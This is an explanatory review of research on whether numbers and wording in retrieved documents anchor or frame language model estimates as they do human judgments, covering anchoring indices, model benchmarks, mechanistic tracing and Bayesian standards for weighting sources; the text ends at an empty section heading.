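# Do retrieved documents anchor and frame language model judgments as they do human ones?

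## What are anchoring, framing and mere exposure, and how are they measured in people and in models?

Psychologists have studied anchoring, framing and mere exposure for decades. In each, something a person has just encountered changes a later judgment, even when it has little or no bearing on that judgment. In anchoring, an arbitrary number can pull an estimate toward it. In framing, the wording of an option can determine whether people choose it. In mere exposure, people can come to like something more just because they have encountered it before.

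Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now also do much of their judging after reading. They often compare products or forecast sales after a search has added several web pages to their input. Researchers can test whether those pages shift a model's answers as an irrelevant number shifts a person's, but they need to define a few terms and choose their comparisons carefully.

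### How a document gets in front of a model

A model's answer depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as all the tokens (words or pieces of words) the model works from when it produces text. These include the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents.

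*Web search tool*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, shows how a retrieved document enters a model's context. In its example, a user asks when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born, and the model writes the search query "claude shannon birth date". Anthropic's servers run the search and return a Wikipedia page with its title, address and date of last update, and the text goes into the context. The model then answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and cites the passage. The example lists 6,039 input tokens for this short question, so the user typed almost none of the text the model was given.

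In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step picks out documents, software adds them to the context, and the model generates an answer from the whole context. In the older form, software compares the question with a stored library and adds the closest passages before the model starts. In the Shannon example, the model itself determines whether to search and for what. A text added either way is a retrieved document.

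An agent repeats this many times. Anthropic's engineers define agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model writes a request to a tool, such as a search engine, a file system or a shop's order form. Software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, which the model uses to write its next request. According to Anthropic, a single-fact question typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison of several things can take ten or more. The results remain in the context for later turns, so a price from the second search can still be there when the agent makes its tenth decision.

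When a long task outgrows the context, developers can have the model summarise the conversation and start afresh from the summary, keep notes in a file and reread them later, or send out subagents that each return a summary, often of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. A number can therefore remain in the context after the page it came from is gone, possibly without any mention of its source. Newer versions of Anthropic's search tool also let the model filter results with code before they reach the context, so the model may not read every page the search finds.

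### Three effects and four kinds of answer

**Anchoring** is the movement of an estimate toward a number seen beforehand, called the anchor. Someone who has just drawn raffle ticket 912 may make a higher guess about the number of sweets in a jar than someone who drew ticket 40. The ticket number is an irrelevant anchor because it carries no information about the jar. A seller's asking price for a house is an informative anchor because the seller presumably knows something about the house.

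**Framing** is a change in choice or judgment caused by describing the same facts in different words. For example, a shopper may buy mince labelled "80% lean" but not the same mince labelled "20% fat".

**Mere exposure** is an increase in liking for something because one has encountered it before, as when a song grows on a listener after several plays. In the closely related illusory truth effect, a statement seems truer because it is familiar, as can happen with a health tip heard a dozen times. For a model, the earlier exposure could occur in the training data or earlier in the context. Retrieved documents work through the context, which experimenters can vary much more easily than the training data.

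These effects appear in four kinds of answer. A factual estimate, such as the length of a river, can be checked against a true value. A choice, such as one between two suppliers, often has no known right answer, but it should stay the same when the wording changes and the facts don't. A rating places liking, quality or apparent truth on a scale. A value judgment says what is good, right or preferable. Experimenters usually have no answer key for value judgments, so a shift shows that the answer can be moved, but not which version was mistaken.

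Even a single value judgment allows several measurements. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, put the same question to a model before and after it had read or discussed something. In their notation the comparison runs from $p(y \mid x, \varnothing)$, the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$ with nothing read, to $p(y \mid x, c)$, the probability once context $c$ has accumulated. They recorded the answer in three ways:

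- a stance for or against a statement;
- a degree of agreement from 0 to 100;
- an action, in which the model picks a tool to complete a task and a second model judges which position the pick implies (supporting veganism is a stance, booking a vegan restaurant is an action).

The three measures can disagree because of how they are calculated. A move from 45 to 55 on the agreement scale flips the stance, while a larger move from 60 to 95 does not. Geng and colleagues also count a change in agreement as positive when the answer moves against its starting side and negative when it moves further toward that side, so going from 30 to 45 counts as +15 and going from 70 to 80 counts as −10.

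### The anchoring index and the framing gap

In the classic anchoring experiment, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed. Then they asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got the number 10 and 45 in the group that got 65.

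The anchoring index turns such a result into a single figure by dividing the difference between the estimates by the difference between the anchors:

$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{median}_{\text{high}} - \text{median}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}} - \text{anchor}_{\text{low}}} = \frac{45 - 25}{65 - 10} = \frac{20}{55} \approx 0.36$$

An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference. An index of 1 means that the estimates differ by as much as the anchors do, as they would if everyone gave the anchor as their answer. Here the typical answers differed by about 3.6 points for every ten points between the two numbers on the wheel.

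The index depends on which anchors the experimenter picks, because an implausibly high anchor increases the denominator and can make a strong effect look weak. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, addressed this by first collecting estimates from a separate calibration group that saw no anchors. They then set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates, which are values some people would have guessed unprompted.

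An unanchored group also makes it possible to measure each anchor separately. The formula in *Cognitive Biases of Consumers’ Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* divides the distance from the unanchored median to the anchored median by the distance from the unanchored median to the anchor. Suppose people who never saw the wheel had given a median of 35. The high anchor would then score (45 − 35)/(65 − 35), or 0.33, and the low one (25 − 35)/(10 − 35), or 0.40. The Chinese researchers had no unanchored median, because people in their pre-survey struggled to estimate how common foodborne disease was without a hint. They used an official prevalence figure instead, so their index mixes the anchor's effect with whatever error people would have made anyway.

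Researchers have applied the index to models largely unchanged. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, asked each model every question 100 times after a high anchor and 100 times after a low one, and compared the medians. They counted a question as clearly anchored only if the difference was statistically significant and the index exceeded 0.4, given that human studies usually find values of about 0.4 to 0.6. The United Nations question, at 0.36, would not qualify under that rule, so a finding such as "a third of questions showed anchoring" depends on the threshold chosen. They also took the absolute value of the index, so a model whose estimates moved away from the anchors scores the same as one whose estimates moved toward them.

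Huang and colleagues used a different measure for irrelevant numbers. For example, they asked for the weight of a pelican with and without the opening sentence "The slot machine stopped on 114", and calculated the average relative change. If the answer is 8 kg without the sentence and 10 kg with it, the change is 0.25. This measures the size of the change but not its direction, so it is not interchangeable with an anchoring index.

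None of these figures measures bias on its own, because each is calculated the same way whether the anchor is random or informative. Suppose a model without search answers that Shannon was born in 1912, and after reading an encyclopedia entry it answers 1916. Its answer has moved all the way to the document's figure, which gives an index of 1, but this is what the search was for. Any movement toward a random number is an error, while movement toward an informative anchor is a bias only when it is larger or smaller than the evidence warrants. How much movement is warranted depends on how reliable the document is compared with the information the model already had.

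For choices, the corresponding measure is the framing gap, which is the share choosing an option under one wording minus the share choosing it under the other, in percentage points. In an invented example, an assistant must pick one of two couriers, and the experimenter runs each wording 100 times. The assistant picks the first courier 71 times when its description reads "92 of 100 parcels arrive on time" and 54 times when it reads "8 of 100 parcels arrive late", so the framing gap is 17 points. The example assumes that no parcels go missing, because the two wordings must carry the same facts. Otherwise, the change may be a sensible response to different information.

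Framing is harder to measure in models because they can also react to changes of wording that nobody would call a frame. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the GPT models' moral preferences. If relabelling the couriers moved the choice by 15 points, a gap of 17 points would be weak evidence of framing.

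Experimenters measure the mere exposure effect by subtracting an item's average rating without prior exposure from its average rating after one or more exposures. They measure the illusory truth effect the same way, using ratings of truth.

### Running the same model with and without the document

People can't forget an anchor at will, so an experimenter who wants to know what they would have said without it has to ask someone else. This is why Tversky and Kahneman compared groups and why Jacowitz and Kahneman needed a calibration group. With a model, the experimenter can ask the same judge both with and without a document, because the weights stay fixed and a fresh session carries nothing over from the last one. The answer to the question alone serves as the baseline. The experimenter then adds the document, changes nothing else, and repeats both versions as often as the budget allows.

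Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) built the tests in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* from such pairs. In one pair, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company has to decide what share of a budget to allocate to a promotion, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The second version is identical except that it first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The model answers the two versions in independent calls, so neither answer is in the context of the other. Asking for an answer before and after the anchor in one conversation would leave the first answer in the context, where it may also act as an anchor.

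The model must stay the same across the runs being compared. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers to use the programming interface instead of the chat website, where memory features and custom instructions can affect the answers. Lin also advises recording the exact version and the date, because providers update models without notice. Lin suggests 5 to 100 runs, depending on how much the answers vary, or running until the average is precise enough, say to within 0.2 on a five-point scale. Repetition is necessary because models usually draw each token at random from a set of likely ones, so answers to the same question often differ even with no document. An experimenter has to subtract that variation before attributing any effect to the document.

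Even with an identical judge, more than one thing can change between conditions. Lin's review describes a pricing study by Gui and Toubia in which a model was told that a product cost $8 instead of $5. The model inferred that competitors' prices and past prices had shifted too, and its simulated demand at first rose with the price. Adding a document also lengthens the context, and Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the context grows. A second control, the same document with a different number or no number, helps address the effect of length. The anchoring index includes this control because it compares high anchors with low ones.

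### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand people

Huang and colleagues' 100 answers per anchor measure how a given model answers a given prompt, so they differ from a survey of 100 people. More answers would make that measurement more precise but wouldn't show how other models or prompts behave. In a human sample, answers vary because people differ in what they know and how they think. Across runs of one model, they vary mostly because tokens are drawn at random, and Lin notes that models' answers often vary less than people's do.

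Answers from one model are not independent observations, and Lin warns that treating them as independent inflates the risk of false positives. Ten questions with 100 runs each give 1,000 answers, enough for a trivial difference to be significant on a standard test. But the experimenter has still tested only ten questions on one model, and supporting a claim about anchoring in general takes more questions and more models rather than more runs.

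A model's runs also cannot stand in for human participants. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small wording changes that greatly altered the meaning of test items, and models' responses then diverged notably from people's. This held even for CENTAUR, a model trained specifically on data from psychology experiments. Different models also disagreed with one another on new items. A model that scored 0.36 on the United Nations question would show as large a shift as the 1974 participants did, but possibly for a different reason.

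## Do irrelevant numbers pull models' estimates as they pull people's?

People's estimates move a long way toward an irrelevant number in some experiments and hardly at all in others. The difference depends largely on whether the experimenter makes them compare the number with the quantity they are about to estimate. Researchers have run experiments with and without this comparison on language models. The models' estimates often move too, but how far depends heavily on how strongly the model already favours an answer.

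### When people compare the number with the answer

Jacowitz and Kahneman asked people a higher-or-lower question and then asked for an estimate, as in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. In one example, cited in *What have I just done?*, people asked whether the Mississippi River is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles gave larger estimates of its length than people asked the same question about 70 miles. Jacowitz and Kahneman found a typical anchoring index of about one half.

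The effect occurs even when the anchor is absurd or the person judging is an expert. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe an experiment in which an anchor of 140 years raised people's estimates of Mahatma Gandhi's age. In another, trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience considered a rape case in which a computer science student, playing the prosecutor, demanded a sentence. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered 12 months. This difference gives an index of roughly 0.35, close to the 0.36 from the wheel of fortune experiment.

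Large replication projects in the 2010s also reproduced anchoring, though they failed to reproduce several other famous effects. In the first Many Labs project (2014), Klein and colleagues reran four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions in 36 samples totaling more than 6,000 participants. All four effects replicated and were larger than in the original study.

The most complete summary is *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes. It finds an average Hedges' g of 0.825, meaning that the high-anchor and low-anchor groups' average estimates differ by 0.825 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, a random member of the high-anchor group would then give a larger estimate than a random member of the low-anchor group about 72% of the time. The effect remains large after corrections for publication bias.

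That average combines very different experiments, and about 94% of the variation between their results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The effect was smaller, or absent, when the anchor was a random number, when it measured something else (such as a height before a question about width), when people could earn money for accuracy, and when the experimenter tried to debias them. The well-known wheel of fortune experiment used a random number, so it belongs to one of the weaker types.

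Comparisons between studies can mislead, because a study with random anchors may also differ from the others in its questions or participants. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* therefore varied the conditions directly, in a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people. More extreme anchors and a heavier mental load increased anchoring, while debiasing and anchors that were less informative about the answer reduced it. Contrary to the meta-analysis, payment for accuracy made little or no difference. People who thought they knew more about the subject were also anchored less.

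### When the number is merely nearby

Psychologists call a number incidental when people encounter it but nobody asks them to compare it with anything. Early evidence suggested that incidental numbers can still influence people's estimates. Mussweiler and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment by Wilson and others in which some participants copied out five pages of numbers between 4421 and 4579, and others copied pages of words. The number copiers then gave higher estimates of how many University of Virginia students would get cancer in the next 40 years.

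Later tests found much weaker evidence of anchoring. Critcher and Gilovich reported in 2008 that the number in a phone's model name, P17 or P97, shifted people's forecasts of its sales, but the second Many Labs project (2018) repeated the experiment with a far larger sample and found essentially no effect. Röseler and colleagues (2021) tried twice to replicate anchoring by numbers flashed too briefly for people to notice, and failed both times.

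Some effect may persist outside the laboratory. The blog Replication Index discusses bids on 1,477 classic cars, where the previous bid for a different car had a small effect on the next bid (about 0.2 standard deviations). But bidders were paying attention to the earlier price, which was also for a classic car. A number with no such connection should have even less influence.

A web page that an assistant reads before making an estimate can contain dozens of numbers, and usually nobody asks the model whether its answer is higher or lower than any of them. The closest human experiments, in which people see a number but aren't asked to compare their answer with it, replicate poorly.

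### Eleven models from 2024 and 2025

Huang and colleagues built their question set, SynAnchors, around the same distinction. Sixty questions follow the two-step procedure. In one, the model first answers whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords and then estimates how many it has. Another 40 questions open with an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, drafted the questions from human examples. Human annotators then looked up the true values and kept questions the models could not already answer.

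The table shows each model's average index, which can be compared with the usual human range of 0.4 to 0.6, and then the share of questions that met the researchers' criteria for clear anchoring.

| Model | Released | Average index, two-step | Two-step questions anchored | Slot-machine questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Sept 2024 | 0.618 | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | May 2024 | 0.606 | 63.0% | 34.2% |
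| Phi-3.5-mini | Aug 2024 | 0.590 | 58.6% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Sept 2024 | 0.500 | 50.0% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.475 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sept 2024 | 0.463 | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 0.394 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | Dec 2024 | 0.389 | 38.5% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.340 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | Apr 2025 | 0.321 | 33.3% | 5.0% |
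| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | Jan 2025 | 0.278 | 31.7% | 15.0% |

Six of the eleven models reached or exceeded the bottom of the human range. The largest models did better, and the two reasoning models had the lowest indexes. The difference is more dramatic for the slot machine, which clearly affected two-thirds of the questions for the smallest Llama model and only one in twenty for Qwen3. On this evidence, large models resemble people in that an unconnected number has little effect on them. (The last two columns use different thresholds, so it is safer to compare models within a column than to compare the columns.)

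Both measures probably overstate the bias somewhat, because a model could reasonably treat a number in a question as a hint about the size of the answer. Tversky and Kahneman's participants watched the wheel spin, whereas the fjord question gives no source for the figure 2,500. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) uses 2,430 versions of an anchoring test to illustrate how small choices like this can change the conclusion.

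The slot-machine measure also ignores the direction of each change, so a model whose answers vary a lot from run to run will score high even if the slot machine has no effect. Huang and colleagues reduced this problem by also requiring a statistically significant difference before counting a question as anchored, but some of the small models' high scores may still reflect erratic answers.

### Where the number acts inside the model, and what Huang's remedies did

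Huang and colleagues also used causal tracing to look for where the anchor enters the computation in Llama-3.1-8B, using ten questions on which the model had shown anchoring. They ran the model on the normal prompt, then on a corrupted version, and then on the corrupted version again with one internal value copied from the normal run. If copying the value for a given word at a given layer restores the original answer, that word mattered at that layer.

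The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered, but no more than the words naming the question's subject. Their influence appeared only in the layers before the middle of the network. Huang and colleagues concluded that anchoring is shallow, in that it happens while the model is still assembling the words' basic meaning.

This may be true of Llama but not of models in general. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) traced the slot-machine effect in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each with and without instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). They gave the models 100 questions with nine answer options and compared each anchored prompt with one in which a string of Xs replaced the number. The relevant connections were concentrated in early layers in Llama, but mostly in middle and later layers in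 Qwen.

Within each model, about two-thirds of the most important connections for high anchors were also among the most important for low anchors. A fix that works for high anchors may therefore work for low ones too. Some connections mattered less after instruction tuning, so a developer would have to check the fix again after further training.

Huang and colleagues tested seven remedies for anchoring on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Without any remedy, Llama showed anchoring on 34.7% of all questions and Qwen on 40.0%.

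- Asking the model to think carefully made things slightly worse, at 36.8% and 43.0%.
- A second turn in which the model could improve its answer also made things worse, at 38.4% and 48.0%.
- Background knowledge that did not contain the answer raised Llama's share to 50.5% and left Qwen's at 40.0%.
- Fine-tuning on unanchored conversations helped a little, at 33.3% and 37.0%.
- Two versions of a decoding method that contrasts the model's early and final layers gave about 38% for Llama and 38% to 40% for Qwen.
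- Having the model set out a standard for judging the question before it answered lowered Llama's share to 24.7%, the best result, but Qwen's was 40.8%.

Qwen's last figure combines two opposite changes. The share of anchored two-step questions fell from 43.3% to 34.5%, while the share for the slot machine rose from 35.0% to 50.0%. The result for background knowledge gives the most reason to doubt that retrieval will cure anchoring, since retrieval also works by giving the model relevant text. But two small models from 2024 are weak evidence.

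### Familiar facts and invented quantities

SynAnchors averages over questions on which a model may have partial information and questions on which it has none. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, September 2026) tested anchoring separately at the extremes of this range, using gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

Bose was worried that a language model might reproduce the expected result from memory, because its training data include textbook accounts of anchoring experiments. To check, Bose wrote two sets of questions. One asked about general knowledge in the usual textbook way, and the other had the same structure but asked about quantities Bose had made up, such as figures for invented commodities. Half of the prompts told the model that it was taking part in a study of anchoring bias, and half presented the task as routine estimation. Bose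 also varied the model's persona, using one sentence to describe it as agreeable or sceptical, or giving no description. Each combination produced 150 to 160 scored answers.

On the familiar facts, the median anchoring index was 0.000 in all six combinations of label and persona. On the invented quantities it ranged from 0.901 to 1.010, which means the model's answer was roughly the anchor itself. Naming the experiment made little difference; with no persona, the index for invented quantities was 0.951 without the label and 1.010 with it. The same model did respond to such a label in Bose's test of social conformity, where it never went along with a wrong majority in the unlabelled version of the textbook task but did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment.

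Bose compares these results with a human index of about 0.49. A simple formula helps show what the comparison means. Suppose that a person's estimate is a weighted average of what they would have said anyway and the anchor:

$$\text{estimate} = (1 - w) \times \text{own guess} + w \times \text{anchor}$$

The anchoring index then equals $w$. Say you vaguely remember that a bridge is about 300 metres long, and somebody mentions 500. If you answer 400, your $w$ is 0.5. If you have just read the length on a plaque, you ignore the 500, and $w$ is 0. If you know nothing about the bridge or how long bridges usually are, you might say 500, and $w$ is 1.

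People often move their estimates part of the way toward an anchor, which Bose attributes to their partial knowledge. In Bose's data, gpt-oss-120B showed no such partial reliance and was always at one extreme or the other.

The study doesn't rule out this behavior in the model, because it had no questions of intermediate difficulty. It covered only facts the model knew and quantities it could not know. Bose says that the design allows for items the model knows to varying degrees, but that nobody has run them yet.

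SynAnchors reports average anchoring indexes between 0.28 and 0.62, but these averages don't show how far a model moves on each question. An average of 0.34 can come from a model that moves about a third of the way to the anchor on every question, or from one that adopts the anchor completely on a third of the questions and ignores it on the rest. For ten of the eleven models in the table, the average index is within 0.04 of the share of questions anchored. For GPT-4o, the figures are 0.340 and 36.7%. All-or-nothing answers would produce this match, but other patterns could too. The index for each question would show which pattern occurred.

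Bose cautions that when the anchor is the only information available about an invented quantity, using it as the estimate may be rational. If so, an index near 1 is not evidence of bias. This defence would not apply to a number that the prompt presents as random.

A median of 0.000 means that at least half of the familiar questions showed no movement toward the anchor, but a minority could still have shown some. Bose also reports that 3% to 4% of the answers about invented quantities were many orders of magnitude above an implausibly small anchor, which a median would not reveal. These results all come from one model, served by one provider at one sampling temperature.

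### Confidence matters more than being right

The model answered Bose's familiar-fact questions correctly and, presumably, with confidence. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, examined correctness and confidence separately. They tested six small models: Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both from 2024, in base and instruction-tuned versions, and two models from January 2025 that DeepSeek made by training Llama and Qwen models on DeepSeek-R1's output.

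Owusu and Feldman used 50 questions with anchors from earlier human experiments. One question is how old Gandhi was when he died, with nine possible answers from 64 to 79. In the anchored versions, the question comes after a sentence saying that a slot machine stopped on 64 or 79. The researchers measured the probability the model gave each of the nine answers instead of having it write one.

They defined certainty as the highest probability the model gave to any candidate when there was no anchor, and measured accuracy by how far the model's average estimate was from the truth. They measured susceptibility by the total variation distance, the amount of probability that moves from some answers to others when the anchor appears. If the model gives 78 a probability of 60% without the slot machine and 50% with it, and the other ten points move to 79, the distance is 0.10.

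Models moved less on questions where they had been more certain. Each standard deviation of added certainty was associated with moving about 0.04 less, or 0.05 less in an analysis that allowed for differences between models and questions. Once Owusu and Feldman accounted for certainty, accuracy made no detectable difference. The main results held when they expanded the set to 99 questions.

Some of this follows from the arithmetic of probabilities. If the slot machine doubles the odds of the answer 79, a starting probability of 10% rises to about 18%. If the model had put nearly all its probability on another answer and only 1% on 79, the same doubling raises 79 to about 2%, a much smaller change. This would also explain why accuracy doesn't matter, because the calculation is the same whether or not the model's most probable answer is correct.

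The parallel with people is fairly close here. Jacowitz and Kahneman found stronger anchoring when people were less confident. The 2,000-person metastudy found less anchoring among people who believed they knew the subject, whether or not they actually knew it.

Owusu and Feldman also found that high anchors moved probabilities more than low ones. The low-anchor results are hard to interpret for the instruction-tuned models, which are closest to the assistants people use. Low numbers moved these models' estimates downward on only 50% to 64% of questions, not much better than chance, while high numbers moved them upward on 78% to 86%. The total variation distance counts movement in any direction, so for low anchors it partly measures how much an odd sentence about a slot machine disturbs the model's output.

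Owusu and Feldman suggest that developers could use low certainty as a warning sign. A system could first ask the model the question without the documents, then flag the estimate if no answer is clearly more likely than the others. This idea is more practical for instruction-tuned models, because the link between certainty and anchoring was more consistent across models after instruction tuning. It would not catch confident mistakes.

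### Models from late 2025 and 2026

The newest results show almost no anchoring on factual questions. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, reports anchoring indexes between −0.03 and 0.04 for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash when the anchor came from a random-number generator. More than half of the questions came from SynAnchors, whose annotators had chosen them because models at the time didn't know the answers. In Jhang's pilot, however, GPT-6.1 Sol knew 80% of the answers without help. The improvement may therefore come more from knowing the answers than from being better at ignoring irrelevant numbers.

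The results differ for questions without a correct answer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models on five of the managerial anchoring scenarios by Malberg and colleagues. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both from late 2025, along with DeepSeek and Qwen models. All seven moved toward the anchor, by an average of 16% of the length of the answer scale, or between one and two steps on a scale with eleven options. The averages for individual models ranged from 11% to 20%.

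Kraishan's results also cast doubt on the idea that reasoning protects against anchoring. The reasoning models in SynAnchors had the lowest scores, but they were also newer than the others and very large. Kraishan switched reasoning on and off in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 without changing anything else about the models, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring. But the range of reasoning lengths was narrow, with Claude averaging at most 620 tokens and GPT-5.1 about 118, and there were only five scenarios.

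Models may have good reason to use the numbers in these scenarios. If somebody asks whether a manager intends to allocate more than 87% of a budget, the figure might suggest what the manager has in mind. The total of two dice gives no such hint about a criminal case. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), researchers repeatedly gave an AI decision model called Jev the same shoplifting case, preceded by a statement of a dice total. The average sentence implied by its answers changed with the total. Yet Jev had chosen the right option in all 500 attempts at each of nine trick questions designed to catch people who answer without thinking.

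## When a retrieved document gives a number, is following it a bias?

Most numbers in retrieved documents are meant to inform, so a model should usually move its estimate some way toward them. Calling such a shift a bias requires a standard for how far the estimate should have moved.

### How far an estimate should move

The standard way to combine two uncertain figures is the same weighted average that helped interpret Bose's results, with more weight on the more precise figure. Call the model's estimate without the document the prior. Then

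$$\text{estimate} = (1-w)\times\text{prior} + w\times\text{document figure}, \qquad w = \frac{1/\sigma_d^2}{1/\sigma_p^2 + 1/\sigma_d^2}$$

where $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_d$ are the standard deviations of the prior and the document figure, roughly how far off each tends to be. The square of a standard deviation is the variance, and one divided by the variance is the precision.

Suppose the prior is 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and the document gives 160 with a standard deviation of 40. The precisions are 1/400 and 1/1,600, so $w$ is 0.2 and the estimate should be 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 160 = 112. An estimate of 100 would give the document too little weight, and 160 would give it too much. A random number has no precision as evidence, so its $w$ should be 0.

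The anchoring index equals $w$ when high and low anchors get the same weight, so the human index of about one half would be appropriate only if the anchor were as accurate as the person's own guess. The formula also assumes that the two figures have independent errors. If the model learned its prior from the retrieved web page during training, reading that page again should change its estimate very little.

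Experimenters rarely know the two standard deviations, but they can test whether a model's shifts change in the right direction:

- **Source reliability.** A more reliable document should move the estimate further. With a standard deviation of 10 instead of 40, the document above would move it to 148.
- **Prior confidence.** A more confident model should move less. If the prior's standard deviation were 40, the estimate would be 130, and if it were 5, about 101.
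- **Implausibility.** A wildly implausible figure should count for less.

The formula doesn't yet produce the last of these, because it gives a document figure of 1,600 the same weight as one of 160, and the estimate would rise to 400. In practice, a figure that far off is probably a misprint or refers to something else. Suppose 5% of document figures are worthless in this way and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a figure is sound, and the weight shrinks in proportion. A document figure of 160 is 99% likely to be sound and still moves the estimate to about 112. At 220 the chance is 82% and the estimate is 120. At 260 the chance is 22% and the estimate falls back to 107, and at 300 the figure has almost no effect. As the document figure rises, the shift should therefore grow at first and then shrink to nothing.

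A model that fails any of the three tests is not using the number as evidence. Even if it passes all three, it may adjust its estimate too much or too little, because the tests measure only the direction of each change.

### Does the source of the number matter?

Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026), in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, collected more than 350,000 price recommendations relevant to all three tests. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, both small models, to set the launch price of an organic cotton T-shirt. The brief included a unit cost of $12, a target profit margin and competitors' price ranges. With no suggested price, Claude's average over 1,000 runs was $63.71 and GPT's was $56.97. In other runs, they added a sentence attributing a suggested price to an intern, a colleague, a manager, a consulting firm, McKinsey, another language model or an unspecified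 "previous analysis".

Claude mostly passed the source test. A suggestion of $52 lowered its average by $2.66 when it came from an intern (a weight of about 0.23) and by $7.92 when it came from McKinsey (about 0.68). The unspecified analysis lowered the average by $6.59, nearly as much as McKinsey. This matters for retrieval, where a figure often comes with only a vague indication of who produced it.

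GPT's behaviour is harder to defend. A suggestion of $70 raised its average by about $11 whether it came from McKinsey or an intern. At $1,000, the intern's suggestion had more influence than McKinsey's ($7.89 against $2.81). When an intern suggested $58, close to the $57 GPT recommended on average without a suggestion, its average rose by $6.07 to roughly $63. No weighted average of $57 and $58 can be $63, so the sentence must have affected the price in some other way. Perhaps the model assumed that an intern would price too low.

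Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested a smaller change of source. Jhang gave models short situations and asked for the probability of a statement before and after one new piece of information. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The new information began with "Here is something else you learned" in one version and "Someone said that" in the other.

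All 15 model set-ups moved in the expected direction when they had "learned" the information, by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points. Attributing it to "someone" instead reduced the movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of them. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, moved 25.3 points when it had "learned" the information and 5.4 points less when the information came from "someone".

The details make this look less like a sensible discount for hearsay. In the small model OLMo-2, the average effect of supporting information fell from 14.4 points to 4.7, while the effect of information against the statement didn't change. GPT-6.1 Sol mainly discounted information against the statement. The share of answers that moved the wrong way also rose, from 9.2% to 11.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 16.3% to 22.1% for OLMo-2. Giving evidence less weight should shrink a movement, not reverse it. The dataset records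 only which way each piece of information should move the probability, so Jhang draws no conclusion about whether the models moved too much or too little.

Other studies find that models use sources in similarly uneven ways. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, varied how informative and reliable the evidence was. True evidence raised models' confidence, as it should under Bayesian theory, but the models did not follow the theory consistently with other kinds of evidence. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, also found that a claim's wording systematically affects how models use it.

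Jhang's literature review cites two more results from 2026. Schuster and colleagues found that when documents conflict, models favor institutions over individuals and social media, though repeating a claim from a weak source can reverse this. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models could barely distinguish reliable from unreliable sources, and gave a source's popularity about twice as much weight as its reliability.

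Labels such as "McKinsey" and "someone" don't establish how much less a model should trust one source than the other. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses a more exact design, pairing a source's estimate with its record, in which earlier reports were judged accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. A source that is right 55% of the time on yes-or-no questions is barely better than a coin toss, so a model that trusted both equally would clearly be wrong.

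Another option is to keep the number the same and change its stated source. In Jhang's anchoring experiment, the number is either 1.5 times the true answer or the true answer divided by 1.5. The prompt attributes it to a random-number generator in one condition and to a reliable reference source in the other. Subtracting the anchoring index in the first condition from the index in the second measures how selectively the model uses sources. A low score isn't necessarily a failure, because ignoring both sources is reasonable when the model can already answer correctly. *AnchorBench*, by Borjigin and colleagues (2026), similarly separates plausible from irrelevant anchors, across different ways a number can enter a prompt.

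### Do confident models move less?

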